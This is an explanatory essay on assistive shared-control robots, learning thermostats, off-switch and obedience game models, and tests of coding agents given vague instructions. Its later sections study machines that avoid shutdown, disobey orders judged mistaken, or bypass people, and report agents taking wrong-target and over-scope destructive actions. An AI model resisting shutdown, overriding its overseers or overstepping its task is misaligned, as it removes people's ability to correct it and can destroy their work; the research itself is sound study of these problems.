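People need this help because a joystick conveys so little information. Each arm of HERB, a research robot at Carnegie Mellon University, has seven joints, while an ordinary joystick has two axes. Steering every joint by hand is slow and tiring, especially for disabled people who depend on such an arm every day. But a wrong guess by the software can do more harm than in a game, because the arm can knock over physical objects such as a glass.

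### Blending two commands

Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, showed that several earlier systems were versions of one formula:

robot's movement = (1 − α) × U + α × P

U is the user's command, P is the robot's own command for reaching the object it predicts, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. At 0 the user has full control, and at 1 the robot does. The weight should rise with the robot's confidence in its prediction. In a short earlier report, Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Assitive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks*, based confidence on distance:

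c = max(0, 1 − d/D)

Here d is the distance to the predicted object, and D is the distance beyond which confidence is zero.

Suppose a cup is 20 cm straight ahead of the gripper and a bottle is 25 cm directly to its right. The user wants the bottle and pushes the joystick right, commanding a speed of 10 cm a second. The robot predicts that the user wants the nearest object, the cup, so it commands 10 cm a second forward. If D is 50 cm, the robot's confidence is 1 − 20/50, or 0.6.

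A timid robot might set α to half its confidence, or 0.3. The gripper then moves right at 7 cm a second and forward at 3 cm a second. After about a second, both objects are just over 18 cm from the gripper, but the bottle is slightly nearer, so the prediction changes to the bottle and the robot starts to help. An aggressive robot might take over completely whenever its confidence exceeds 0.5, so it would set α to 1 and drive to the cup, whatever the user did with the joystick.

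The people who tested the formula could escape this trap because HERB measured distance from the user's pose, not its own. They steered the robot by moving their arms in front of a body-tracking sensor, so they could change the prediction by reaching towards the right object, even while HERB's arm was going to the wrong one.

### When strong help pays off

*Teleoperation with Intelligent and Customizable Interfaces* (Dragan, Srinivasa and Lee, 2013) gives the fullest account of the test. Eight students used HERB to grasp the farther of two objects on a table. The researchers controlled whether the robot's guess was right. In some trials they gave it the correct target, and in others it predicted the nearer object until the user's arm came closer to the correct one. They made some tasks hard by putting the target at the limit of the user's reach.

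Each participant tried two kinds of help on each task. In the timid mode, the robot's share of control, α, rose with its confidence but levelled off before the robot had full control. In the aggressive mode, the robot took over as soon as its confidence passed a threshold.

| Task | Faster mode | Preferred mode |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, guess right | About the same | Evenly split |
| Hard, guess right | Aggressive | Aggressive |
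| Easy, guess wrong | Timid | Timid |
| Hard, guess wrong | Timid | Timid |

A wrong guess added about 30 seconds to a task, more than the 23 seconds a hard target added. The aggressive mode was 19 seconds slower on average, but only because the researchers had made the robot guess wrong half the time. They estimated that this mode would be faster overall if the robot guessed wrong less than 16% of the time.

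In Horvitz's formula, that corresponds to a threshold probability of 84%, which means a wrong guess in the aggressive mode lost about five times as much time as a right one saved. This estimate is rough, because it comes from eight users and staged mistakes. The true threshold is probably higher, because the estimate counts only time. Users who had seen the robot make a mistake said they no longer trusted the aggressive mode and could not tell from the robot's movements whether it was right.

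Users generally preferred whichever mode was faster (the correlation was 0.66). But on easy tasks where the robot guessed correctly, some preferred the timid mode even though it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control. Others followed the aggressive robot's movements with their own arms and did not realize that it had taken over.

Earlier studies seemed to disagree about how much help users want. In a study by You and Hauser, users preferred aggressive help. Kim and colleagues studied people with spinal cord injuries and found that they preferred manual control, even though it took more mental effort. Dragan and Srinivasa think the results differed because one study's tasks were harder than the other's, which fits their own finding that people value help more when they cannot easily manage without it.

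### Helping before the goal is clear

With blending, the robot first picks the most likely object, so it gives little help at the start of a movement, when it often isn't confident in its pick. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, built a robot that helps the person move towards all the likely objects at once.

Their robot uses Bayes' rule to estimate the probability that the user wants each object. Its user model assumes people tend to steer efficiently, so a push that shortens the route to the cup raises the cup's probability. The calculation uses only the user's inputs, not where the arm has gone. Otherwise, a robot that had drifted towards the cup would count its own drift as evidence that the user wanted the cup. LookOut risked a similar mistake when it learned from calendar visits that its own offers had prompted.

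The robot then works out, for each possible movement, how costly it would be to go on and reach each object, and averages those costs:

Q(movement) = Σ p(g) × Q_g(movement)

Here p(g) is the probability that the user wants object g, and Q_g is the total cost of making the movement and then continuing to g. The robot chooses the movement with the lowest average cost. The costs include a penalty for departing from the user's command, so the user's input still directly affects the robot's choice.

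Suppose a cup and a canteen are both 30 cm ahead of the gripper, the cup 10 cm to the left and the canteen 10 cm to the right, and each is equally likely to be the target. If α depends on how much more likely one object is than the other, blending gives no help. Averaging still helps move the gripper forward, because both objects require forward movement and only the leftward and rightward parts cancel. If the cup's probability then rises to 70% and the robot is minimizing the average distance left to travel, the help points slightly left, by 1 cm for every 7.5 cm forward. When the gripper is directly between the two objects, no movement brings it closer to both, so the robot waits for clearer input from the person.

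Target gravity also averaged over several targets, but its weights did not depend on where the player was aiming. Javdani and colleagues base the weights on what the user does, so a push to the left immediately shifts the help to the left. The robot never asks a question or moves just to find out the goal, because the user's next push will provide more information anyway.

Ten people with experience in robotics used two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup, once each with the new method and once each with blending. They were significantly faster with the new method and moved the joysticks less. This may be partly because the new method helped from the start, while the version of blending in the test gave no help until the robot's hand was near an object.

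Even so, users tended to prefer blending. They rated how much they would like to use each system, giving blending an average of 4.9 out of 7 and the faster method 4.1. When they compared the two directly, on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (the faster method), with 4 meaning no preference, the average was 2.9. With ten people, neither result was statistically significant, but neither suggested that users preferred the faster method. Users knew they had been faster with it. One said so, but still disliked the feeling that the robot had a mind of its own.

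The recorded movements suggest why opinions differed. One user who liked the new method let the robot do most of the steering and stepped in only to correct its course. This user never steered in one direction, because the robot always moved the arm that way towards all three objects. Users who preferred blending often pushed against the robot. Javdani and colleagues show one such user, who still finished sooner than with blending. The robot may have been right about the object but wrong about the route, which the method's simple cost function did not capture well.

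Their user model also assumes that people steer as if they had no help. In an experiment by Aronson and Short (2024), however, participants who steered a ball to pop bubbles on a computer screen noticed when the assistance changed and worked out new ways of steering to improve their scores.

Users can adapt to improve the robot's guesses. Dragan and colleagues showed four people what the robot HERB was predicting and encouraged them to make their intent clearer. They learned to exaggerate, swinging the arm wide to the left when they wanted the object on the left. On a scale from −1 (confidently wrong) to 1 (confidently right), the average prediction score rose from 0.19 to 0.27. Four other people practised with a simulated robot that had human proportions, and the score doubled from 0.21 to 0.42. HERB's joints and limbs differ from a person's, so its users had more trouble making the movements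 they intended.

### Measuring the sense of agency

Javdani and colleagues asked users whether they felt in control, but people may answer according to how well the task went. *I did that! Measuring Users' Experience of Agency in their own Actions* (Coyle, Moore and colleagues, 2012) used an indirect measure based on how people perceive time. If you deliberately press a button and a beep follows, the interval between them seems shorter than it was, but if a machine pushes your finger onto the button, the interval seems longer. Psychologists therefore treat shorter estimates as a sign of a stronger sense of agency, the feeling of causing an outcome oneself.

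In the experiment, 24 people moved a mouse pointer from the centre of a screen to a target of their choice on the left or right. A beep sounded 150, 400 or 700 milliseconds later, and they estimated the delay, which they believed varied randomly between 50 and 950 milliseconds. As they moved, software pulled the pointer towards the nearest target, much as target gravity does. At the mild and medium levels of help, it did so only while the person was moving the mouse. At the high level, it carried the pointer to the target as soon as the pointer left the starting area. Each person made 36 estimates at each level.

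| Assistance | Average error in the estimated delay |
|---|---|
| None | −17 ms |
| Mild | −16 ms |
| Medium | +10 ms |
| High | +5 ms |

Mild help made no measurable difference to the sense of agency, but the estimates jumped between the mild and medium levels, the only significant difference between neighbouring levels. The researchers had expected the sense of agency to fall steadily as assistance increased. Coyle and colleagues suggest there may be a tipping point, below which software can help without making people feel less in control. Four levels are too few to show where it is or how sharp it is, and people varied widely, with standard deviations of 71 to 86 milliseconds.

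Participants' comments suggest that they noticed even the mild help. If so, people can know software is helping them and still feel the action is their own, which weakens the case for hiding aim assistance. In this experiment, the software was very unlikely to pull the pointer to the wrong target, so the sense of agency fell even though the software was doing what people wanted. Wrong guesses might reduce it further, but the experiment did not test them.

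Time estimates may not measure what users mean by control. Bergström (2022) points out that objective measures and people's own reports may refer to different senses of control. The people who complained about the robot's independence might have been objecting to something that time estimates cannot detect, such as not knowing where the arm would go next.

### Vision and language models

The robots described so far choose from a list of goals that their designers supplied. If the user's goal is not on the list, the robot helps with the wrong one. In *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, Zurek, Bobu and colleagues have the robot check whether any goal it knows explains the user's input. If none does, it returns control to the user, watches what they do, and adds the new goal to its list.

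Models trained on images and text can instead draw up the list from what the camera shows. Liu, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *CASPER*, give the example of a user moving a jar of pasta towards a laptop and a cooking pot. Even if the laptop is closer, the user probably wants to pour the pasta into the pot. A distance formula misses this, but a model that has learned what people do with pasta can rate the pot as the more likely target.

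CASPER runs in the background while the user drives the robot. It uses GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to list plausible actions, such as picking up the jar or pushing the door. It then calls the model several more times in parallel, each time to choose the likeliest action based on recent camera images and movements. CASPER suggests an action aloud only if enough of these calls agree, and the user presses a key to accept or reject it. If the user accepts, the robot carries out the action by itself and then returns control to the user.

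LookOut asked the user first when it was fairly confident and acted without asking when it was very confident. CASPER waits until it is confident, and even then asks the user to confirm. This suits a robot that may take half a minute to carry out an action and could spill something, because pressing a key is little trouble compared with a mistake. Users also know exactly when the robot is in control.

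Thirteen people tested CASPER on three multi-step tasks, using a wheeled robot with two arms. They compared it with full manual control and with two older methods, one that predicted the user wanted the nearest object and one that applied Bayes' rule to the user's inputs. The older methods worked only for grasping, so the researchers used CASPER's choice of action and used the older methods only to predict the object.

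| | Tasks completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Manual control | 76.4% | 256 s |
| Nearest object | 40.3% | 248 s |
| Bayes' rule | 45.0% | 253 s |
| CASPER | 88.9% | 219 s |

Both older methods did much worse than no help, because they often chose the wrong object and users had to correct them. Users also rated CASPER as more satisfying, and it required less mental effort. In separate tests on recorded movements, CASPER made more false predictions when it didn't require several answers to agree. All 13 participants were able-bodied. People with limited movement, whom such robots are partly meant to help, might find the joystick harder to use and value the help more.

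*Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026) divides the work differently. Its robot runs on a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a spoken request directly into arm movements. Such models usually identify the object the user means but often fail to grasp it. *Assistron*'s model had succeeded in only about 47% of attempts in an outside benchmark. So the robot moves the arm near the object by itself, then asks the user to take over for the delicate part. It asks when its wrist camera indicates that contact is close and the model is about to open or close the gripper. The user can also take over at any time by moving the joystick.

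While the user is steering, Assistron treats the joystick command as an imprecise measurement of the movement the user intends and combines it with the model's prediction using Bayes' rule. If the uncertainty in each follows a bell curve, the best estimate is Dragan and Srinivasa's blend with α = s_u² / (s_u² + s_p²), where s_u is the spread of the user's errors and s_p is the spread of the model's prediction. The robot's share, α, rises when the joystick is imprecise and falls when the model's prediction is uncertain. Assistron's predictions are more complicated than bell curves, so it applies the user's command as a correction at each stage of the calculation that generates the movement.

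In the user study, people had seven minutes to rearrange objects on a table to match a picture that the robot had not seen. Song and colleagues report that people completed significantly more of the work with Assistron than with the model following spoken requests alone, and that using Assistron took significantly less mental and physical effort than steering with the joystick throughout.

### AssistanceZero

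All of these robots choose among a handful of objects or actions. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistant for a task with far more possible goals, helping a person build a house in *Minecraft*, a game in which players place and break cubic blocks. Only the person can see the blueprint, and the two cannot talk, so the assistant has to infer the design from the blocks the person places and breaks. The building space measures 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, with ten types of block (counting air), which allows more than 10^400 possible houses.

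The researchers treat this as an assistance game, in which a person and an assistant share a goal that only the person knows at first. The pair gains a point for each block correctly placed or removed and loses a point for each mistake. If the assistant is 70% sure that a spot should hold a wooden plank, placing one there earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average. If only the points from that action count, the assistant should place a block whenever it is more than 50% sure the block is correct, as Horvitz's formula also implies.

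A standard training method called PPO produced an assistant that did almost nothing. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong and lost it points, so it learned to stop building. Even after much tuning, it built only about 7% of the house.

AssistanceZero separates guessing from acting. It adapts AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by looking ahead through possible moves. A neural network predicts which type of block belongs in each spot and what the person will do next. The assistant uses these predictions to simulate many sequences of moves by itself and the person, estimates how many points each sequence would earn, and picks the most promising action. The predictions become more accurate as the person builds. The assistant can do some jobs with little information, such as digging out a foundation once the person has marked its outline, but decorations depend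 on details it may not be able to guess.

To train the assistant, the researchers needed a user model that could stand in for a person over thousands of games. They recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions and compared several models with them:

| User model | House completed after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Plans for the best score | 97% | 100% |
| Imitates recorded people | 17% | 71% |
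| Combines imitation and planning | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | 42% | 95% |

The planner built far too efficiently and predicted people's actions poorly. The imitator predicted them well, but its small errors accumulated, so it built too slowly. A combination of the two matched people's behavior most closely overall, and assistants trained with these combined models also worked best with the other simulated builders. An assistant designed for perfectly efficient users is likely to misinterpret what ordinary users do.

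In tests where the combined model simulated the person, AssistanceZero built about 26% of the house and cut the simulated person's building actions from 245 to 179. Another assistant, trained to imitate an expert human helper, built about 3% and saved about four actions. The comparison is not entirely even, because the second assistant had only a few recorded sessions to learn from.

Sixteen people then took part in the study. After a practice round, each built the same house four times: alone, with AssistanceZero, with the imitating assistant, and with an expert human player. The order varied, and the researchers did not tell participants which assistant they had. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 on average, the imitating assistant's at 1.7 and the human expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero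 than alone.

Participants were particularly impressed by how the Minecraft assistant responded to corrections. In one example, it built the walls too high. When the person broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant inferred the right height and removed the rest. Nobody had programmed this rule; it follows from treating each action as evidence about the goal, since a person who wanted high walls would have had no reason to break the block. By contrast, when a player types UNDO in a text adventure, the game reverses the wrong guess, but the parser doesn't learn from the correction.

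Laidlaw and colleagues propose training language models in a similar way, with chat messages as the moves, and expect this to encourage the models to ask clarifying questions. But mistakes are easy to correct in *Minecraft*, where anyone can remove a wrong block with one action. The participants also had a fixed blueprint on the screen. Someone who designs a house while building it may break a block just to see how the wall looks without it, and an assistant that takes this as a correction could tear down the rest of the row.

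## A learning thermostat and models of obedience

Like the *Minecraft* assistant, the Nest thermostat inferred what people wanted from what they did, but it did so in real homes for months at a time. Its owners often overruled it for reasons that no longer applied the next day, and the thermostat could not detect that change. Researchers have also built mathematical models of what a machine should conclude when a person overrules it, and when it should allow the override.

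### The Nest thermostat

The Nest went on sale in October 2011 for $249, when an ordinary programmable thermostat cost $30 to $40. It was the first mass-market thermostat in the United States to use machine learning. Its Auto-Schedule feature built a heating and cooling schedule from the owner's manual changes over about a week, then kept adjusting it. Its Auto-Away feature switched to an energy-saving temperature if the motion sensor detected nobody for about two hours.

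Yang and Newman (2013), in *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, interviewed 23 people in 19 households between February and September 2012. In ten of the households, one person also kept a diary for three weeks, noting when people came and went, what they changed on the thermostat and how they felt about it. Of the 19 people mainly in charge of the thermostat, 18 were men. Most participants were well off and keen on new technology, so they were probably better placed than most owners to make the thermostat work.

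Most participants liked the Nest, mainly for its design and phone app, but they were less happy with the learning. Yang and Newman name nine who thought it remembered their settings well enough and eight who thought the learning worked badly. Many of the nine kept regular hours or steady temperatures. One man among the eight had turned the temperature down because his pregnant daughter was visiting and disliked the heat, and the Nest learned the change as a daily preference. In February he said the Nest worked well, but by August he was thinking of uninstalling it because it was "too controlling and not enough adaptive to our immediate needs".

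Another participant called the Nest "arrogant" because it did not hold a temperature chosen that evening through the night. Both owners wanted an override to take full effect immediately without necessarily changing the days that followed, even though their complaints sound like opposites.

Auto-Away made mistakes of its own. One man was working at home when the house warmed to about 80°F because the sensor had not detected him. He turned the feature off, but still walked past the thermostat once an hour for the next six hours to make sure it detected him. A week later, the air conditioning ran all day in his empty house. He regretted turning Auto-Away off, but he didn't trust it enough to turn it back on.

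### How owners tried to correct it

Many owners checked the learned schedule and edited it by hand. One found after the first week that his was "all over the map", so he erased it and limited himself to three changes a day so that the Nest would have less to learn. Later he deleted the temporary changes it had learned, and the Nest stopped learning altogether. He never found out why and thought it was probably his own fault.

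Another owner pressed the display to tell the Nest he was at home whenever Auto-Away came on by mistake. When Auto-Away stopped coming on, he suspected he had corrected it too often. Months later, he decided the thermostat was in a bad place for detecting movement.

Owners who gave up on a feature had usually lost track of what the Nest was learning from them, so they could not tell how to correct it. One found it easier to write the schedule himself than to guess how the Nest would interpret his changes. Another household stopped relying on Auto-Away after it failed for several days during the hottest week, and programmed a schedule instead. One household had abandoned the thermostat entirely by the end of the study.

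Yang and Newman suggest "exception flagging", in which the thermostat learns from every change except those the owner marks as exceptional. They admit that people can't always tell at the time whether a change is exceptional. For example, a daughter who comes for the weekend may stay for a month.

### One override or a new habit?

When someone turns down a thermostat, they clearly want a lower temperature now, but it is hard to infer how long they will want it and in what circumstances.

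Repeated changes help a thermostat tell a lasting preference from a passing reason. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one change in five reflects a lasting preference, and that owners repeat those changes the next day 90% of the time but repeat the others only 20% of the time. After one change, the probability of a lasting preference is 20%. If the owner makes the same change the next day, it rises to about 53%, and after a third day to about 84%. But an owner whose guest stays for a week may also make the change every day, so the repeats don't distinguish a visit from a new habit.

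According to Google's *How Nest thermostats learn*, older models learn only from two or more similar changes after about the first week. Changes on two weekdays in a row alter the schedule for all five weekdays, and changes on a Friday and Saturday alter it for the whole week. The thermostat would therefore ignore changes made by a guest who stayed one night, but not by one who stayed for a long weekend. It also has little evidence to learn from. *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics* (2019), which covers 1,401 people living alone, found that the average occupant changed the temperature by hand only 0.9 times a day.

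Nest Labs' *Enhanced Auto-Schedule* (2014) describes a redesign of the Nest that also counts a lack of changes as a sign that people are satisfied. This is a riskier inference. One woman in Yang and Newman's study had found her previous thermostat so confusing that she wore a sweatshirt indoors in summer instead of raising the temperature. A thermostat that took her inaction for satisfaction would have kept the room too cold for her.

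Nest Labs tested the redesign in a six-week trial. It told all participants that they had the new version but gave half of them the old one. People with the new version changed the temperature 8% less often and edited the schedule 31% less often than people with the old one. Nest Labs concludes that the new version adapted better, but this relies on the same assumption about inaction, since people also make fewer changes when they give up. In a survey afterwards, 46% of people with the new version said they preferred it to the previous one, and 36% of people with the old version said the same of theirs, although it had not changed.

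Another option is to ask before changing the schedule. Pisharoty (2014), in *ThermoCoach*, installed sensors in 39 homes for three months to compare three approaches. A system that worked out when people were at home and recommended schedules to them cut energy costs by 5% compared with programmable thermostats, while the Nest's schedules raised costs by 7%. This was a small pilot, and the two systems also learned from different data, so asking may not explain the difference. According to Google's *Use Smart Schedule on your Nest Learning Thermostat (4th gen)*, the newest Nest lets owners choose whether it applies what it learns automatically, suggests each change for approval, or leaves the schedule alone.

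AI agents that remember their users face the same problem. *HabitusMem* (2026) points out that a gift someone chooses for a friend reveals little about the giver's own taste. It proposes storing each belief about the user with the evidence for it, the situations it applies to and whether it still holds. *TellOnce* (2026) tries to turn a single correction of a coding agent into a lasting rule that applies neither too widely nor too narrowly.

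### The off-switch game

A machine can learn from an override only if it allows one, and a machine pursuing almost any goal has some reason to resist, because it can't achieve the goal while it is off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when a machine would have a reason not to disable its off switch.

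In their game, a machine can take an action that is worth U to a person. The machine is designed to do whatever is best for the person, but it isn't given the value of U, which may be negative. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the machine off. Being off is worth 0.

If the machine decides alone, it should act when the expected value of U is positive and switch itself off otherwise, which earns max(E[U], 0) on average. If it waits, and the person never makes a mistake, the action happens only when U is positive, which earns E[max(U, 0)]. Waiting is always at least as good:

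E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Waiting is never worse because max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, so its average can't be less than E[U] or 0. Waiting is strictly better if U could be either positive or negative, even if the machine is almost certain which it is. The advantage is the value of information, because the person's decision reveals whether the action is good before it happens.

For example, suppose U is either +10 or −10, and the machine is 95% sure that it is +10. Acting gives 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9.0 on average. Waiting for a person who never errs gives 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, because the person blocks the action when U is −10.

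Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision 20% of the time. They allow the good action only 80% of the time, which contributes 0.95 × 0.8 × 10 = 7.6, and allow the bad one 20% of the time, which costs 0.05 × 0.2 × 10 = 0.1. Waiting then earns only 7.5, so the machine does better by ignoring them. If it is only 60% sure that the action is good, waiting is better again:

| Probability that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for a perfect judge | Wait for a judge who errs 20% of the time |
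|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9.0 | 9.5 | 7.5 |
| 60% | 2.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 |

If p is the probability that the action is good and e is the person's error rate, acting earns 10 × (2p − 1) and waiting earns 10 × (p − e). Waiting is better whenever p is less than 1 − e, which is when the person is more likely to be right than the machine. With a 20% error rate, the machine should stop waiting once it is more than 80% sure.

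That rule holds only when a good action helps as much as a bad one hurts. If the bad outcome is −100 and the machine is 95% sure that the action is good, acting yields an average of 4.5, while waiting for the same fallible person yields 6.6. As in Horvitz's formula, the more harm a mistake would do, the more confident a machine needs to be before it acts alone.

### Fallible people and overconfident machines

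Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows quite well what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

Their own model of human error is more realistic than a fixed 20%, because the person makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the machine's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it gains this much by waiting instead of taking the better of its other two options:

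Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π is the probability that the person allows the action, and π′ is how quickly π rises with U, so E[π′] measures how closely the person's decisions follow their interests. Pr(C) is the probability that they overrule the machine's best guess. Waiting is worthwhile when the machine is unsure and the person is discerning, but not when the machine is confident and the person is erratic. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends this result to any pattern of beliefs and errors, arguing that the bell curve and this model of human error are unrealistic in most cases.

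Designers can't solve the problem by making the machine as unsure as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it more likely to wait but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

The simple rule about who is more likely to be right can also fail with several machines. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) models two machines that can each ask the same person for guidance. If each machine's best move may depend on the other's, a machine can become more willing to accept supervision as the person becomes less reliable.

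### Following orders or inferring preferences

The off-switch game covers one decision, whereas *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a person who gives a robot a long series of orders. Each possible action has several features, such as how long it takes and what it costs, and its value to the person is a weighted sum of those features. The person knows the weights but the robot doesn't. The person usually orders the best action but sometimes makes a mistake, more often when little is at stake. The robot can follow the order or do something else.

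An obedient robot follows every order, including the mistakes. A robot can instead estimate the person's preferences from all the orders so far and take the action that is best according to its estimate. Milli and colleagues prove that if this second robot has the right user model and applies Bayes' rule, it does at least as well on average as the obedient one, and better unless the person always orders the best action. The person's preferences stay the same from one order to the next while their mistakes vary, so the robot can use thirty earlier orders to detect that the thirty-first is a mistake.

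In the simulations, which involved no real people, a robot that inferred preferences obeyed less as it learned, until it followed only correct orders. It eventually helped unreliable people the most, since they made more mistakes for it to prevent, but it took longer to learn what they wanted.

### When the user model leaves something out

This advantage can disappear if the user model omits something the person cares about. Suppose a driverless car's model of its owner includes only a desire to save time and money. The motorway takes 30 minutes and costs $3. The coast road takes 40 minutes and costs $4, but the owner enjoys the view and asks for that route. Because the coast road is both slower and more expensive, the car treats the request as a mistake and takes the motorway, however often the owner asks.

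Simulated robots with missing features disobeyed more than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that simply followed orders. Extra, irrelevant features did much less harm. They made robots more obedient, but these robots still did better than one that followed every order. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few.

They also suggest a way for the robot to detect an omission. The robot chooses the weights that make the person's orders most probable. This is simpler than full Bayesian inference, and the robot behaves the same way even if it is wrong about how often the person errs. With only one order to learn from, it should nearly always agree with that order, because some weights usually make the order the best choice.

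The robot starts by obeying every order for a trial period. For each order separately, it finds the weights that fit best and checks whether the order is the best action under those weights. If too many orders fail, the model is probably missing something, and the robot continues to obey. If nearly all pass, it starts to rely on its own estimates. With a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than one that skipped the check when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

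The check finds orders that the model can't explain, so it would work for the car, whose model can't explain why anyone would choose the coast road. It would not have helped the Nest, because the Nest's model could explain a lower temperature setting as a preference for cooler rooms, even though the real reason was a visiting daughter.

Errors in a machine's model of the user can also undermine the off-switch result. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) examines this problem. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarizes it, a machine that starts with wrong assumptions about a person's values or reliability may still refuse to be switched off.

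### When the machine knows something the person doesn't

In the off-switch game, the person knows everything relevant to the decision. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show that a machine acting in the person's interests can have a reason to avoid shutdown if it knows something the person doesn't.

In their main example, a person asks an assistant to delete some files. The person's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the person knows which. The assistant writes code that works on only one of the two, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

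| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks before running the code. A person with version 1.0 faces an average payoff of −1 and says no. A person with version 2.0 faces an average of +2 and says yes. The pair earns 1 on average.

The person and the assistant can do better if the assistant runs version 1.0 code without asking, since the worst result is −1, and asks only about version 2.0 code. The person can then infer that any question is about version 2.0 code, and says yes only if the computer runs 2.0. The average payoff rises to 1.75. The best policy gives the person no chance to stop the version 1.0 code, even though nobody has made a mistake and both want the same thing.

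The obvious remedy is for the assistant to say which code it has written. If it always does this and then asks, the person can make the right choice every time, and the average payoff rises to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant that can tell the person everything it has observed never needs to bypass them. But in other examples, partial remedies make the assistant ask less often. This happens when the person is given more information, or when the assistant can send a limited number of extra messages.

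Garber and colleagues argue that a machine that avoids shutdown to maximize a person's payoffs could do harm even if it earns the person more, because the payoffs may not capture everything the person wants. Some researchers therefore want a machine to defer to people however sure it is of what they want. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes a small set of objectives that guarantee such deference in an adapted version of this game.

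### Comparing the models with the thermostat

The models assume that the machine is already trying to do what is best for the person. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes building such a machine as a difficult open problem. The models also assume one person with fixed preferences who sometimes makes mistakes. The man who turned down the temperature for his daughter had not made a mistake, and his own taste in temperatures may not have changed. The temperature he wanted depended on who was in the house, which the Nest could not detect.

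Most households also contained more than one person. One participant set the schedule by hand so that the Nest would not learn from family members, who supposedly chose extreme temperatures and forgot to change them before going out. Software that assumes the same person always turns the dial will treat a disagreement between household members as one person's error or change of mind.

In the off-switch game, the person learns of the action before it happens, but the Nest changed the temperature without asking, so owners could object only once they noticed. In four of the ten households that kept diaries, Auto-Away at some point failed to come on while everyone was out. Nobody was home to override it, so the lack of an override did not mean that anyone approved.

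These models also assume that overruling the machine has no downside for the person. Freedman and Gleave showed in 2022 that the main results of the off-switch game depend on this assumption, as Garber and colleagues note. When the machine in the worked example was 95% sure, waiting for a perfect judge earned only 0.5 more than acting, so a question would not be worth asking if it bothered the person by more than that. If a thermostat asked about every adjustment, the bother would soon exceed the gain.

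Yang and Newman studied only 19 households with an early version of one product, so they can show how these assumptions fail but not how often. Their study also contradicts the assumption that people give orders without considering what the machine will learn from them. The owner who limited himself to three changes a day did so to train the Nest. If the Nest treated those changes as a full record of when he was too hot or too cold, it would underestimate how often he was uncomfortable.

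## Coding and research agents given underspecified instructions

In the off-switch game, the machine has an explicit measure of its uncertainty about what the person wants. But an AI agent given a vague instruction first has to detect that something is missing, and the instruction may give no sign of it. Since 2025, several research groups have tested agents by removing details from clear instructions and recording whether the agents asked, guessed or stopped.

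Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, built a test called UnderSpecBench from 69 routine jobs in software operations, such as deleting old branches, rolling back releases and silencing alerts. They based each job on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the behaviour of a real tool.

### One task in 32 wordings

One of the 69 tasks is to delete a stale branch, which is a separate line of work on a project's code that nobody uses any more. A project usually has several branches, and deleting the wrong one can destroy a colleague's unfinished work.

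For each task, the researchers wrote one fully explicit instruction by hand and derived 31 others by swapping phrases. They used four levels of clarity for the action, four for the target, and two levels of potential damage. That makes 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 versions of each task and 2,208 prompts in all. The wordings below are invented to illustrate the levels:

| What changes | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Nothing (fully explicit) | "Delete the branch alex/login-test from the sandbox project." |
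| Target less clear | "Delete Alex's test branch from the sandbox project." |
| Target vaguest | "Delete the old one from the sandbox project." |
| Action vague | "alex/login-test is still hanging around, and we release tomorrow." |
| More potential damage | "Delete the branch alex/login-test from the shared production project." |

All 32 versions had the same project files and the same correct outcome, so any difference in behaviour came from the wording. The agents worked in isolated containers, with real copies of lighter tools such as Git and realistic imitations of heavier services. They could run any command without asking for permission.

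A program compared the state of the project before and after each run and checked for two kinds of error. A wrong-target error is an action on an object other than the one the user meant, such as deleting a branch that a colleague still needs. An over-scope error is an action broader or more destructive than the task needed, such as deleting every branch with "test" in its name. A run counted as a safe success only if the agent did what the user wanted and made neither error.

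### What happened as the wording became vaguer

Ji and colleagues tested five combinations of a model and the program that runs its commands. In runs where the agent acted, it broke at least one boundary 55.8% to 67.8% of the time, depending on the combination. The paper's abstract describes these figures as shares of all runs, but the full results show that agents broke a boundary in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs.

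This table compares the clearest and vaguest levels of each kind of wording. The last three columns count only runs in which the agent acted:

| | Agent acted | Safe success | Wrong target | Over-scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target clearest | 70.9% | 67.9% | 9.6% | 31.4% |
| Target vaguest | 59.5% | 8.6% | 75.1% | 87.0% |
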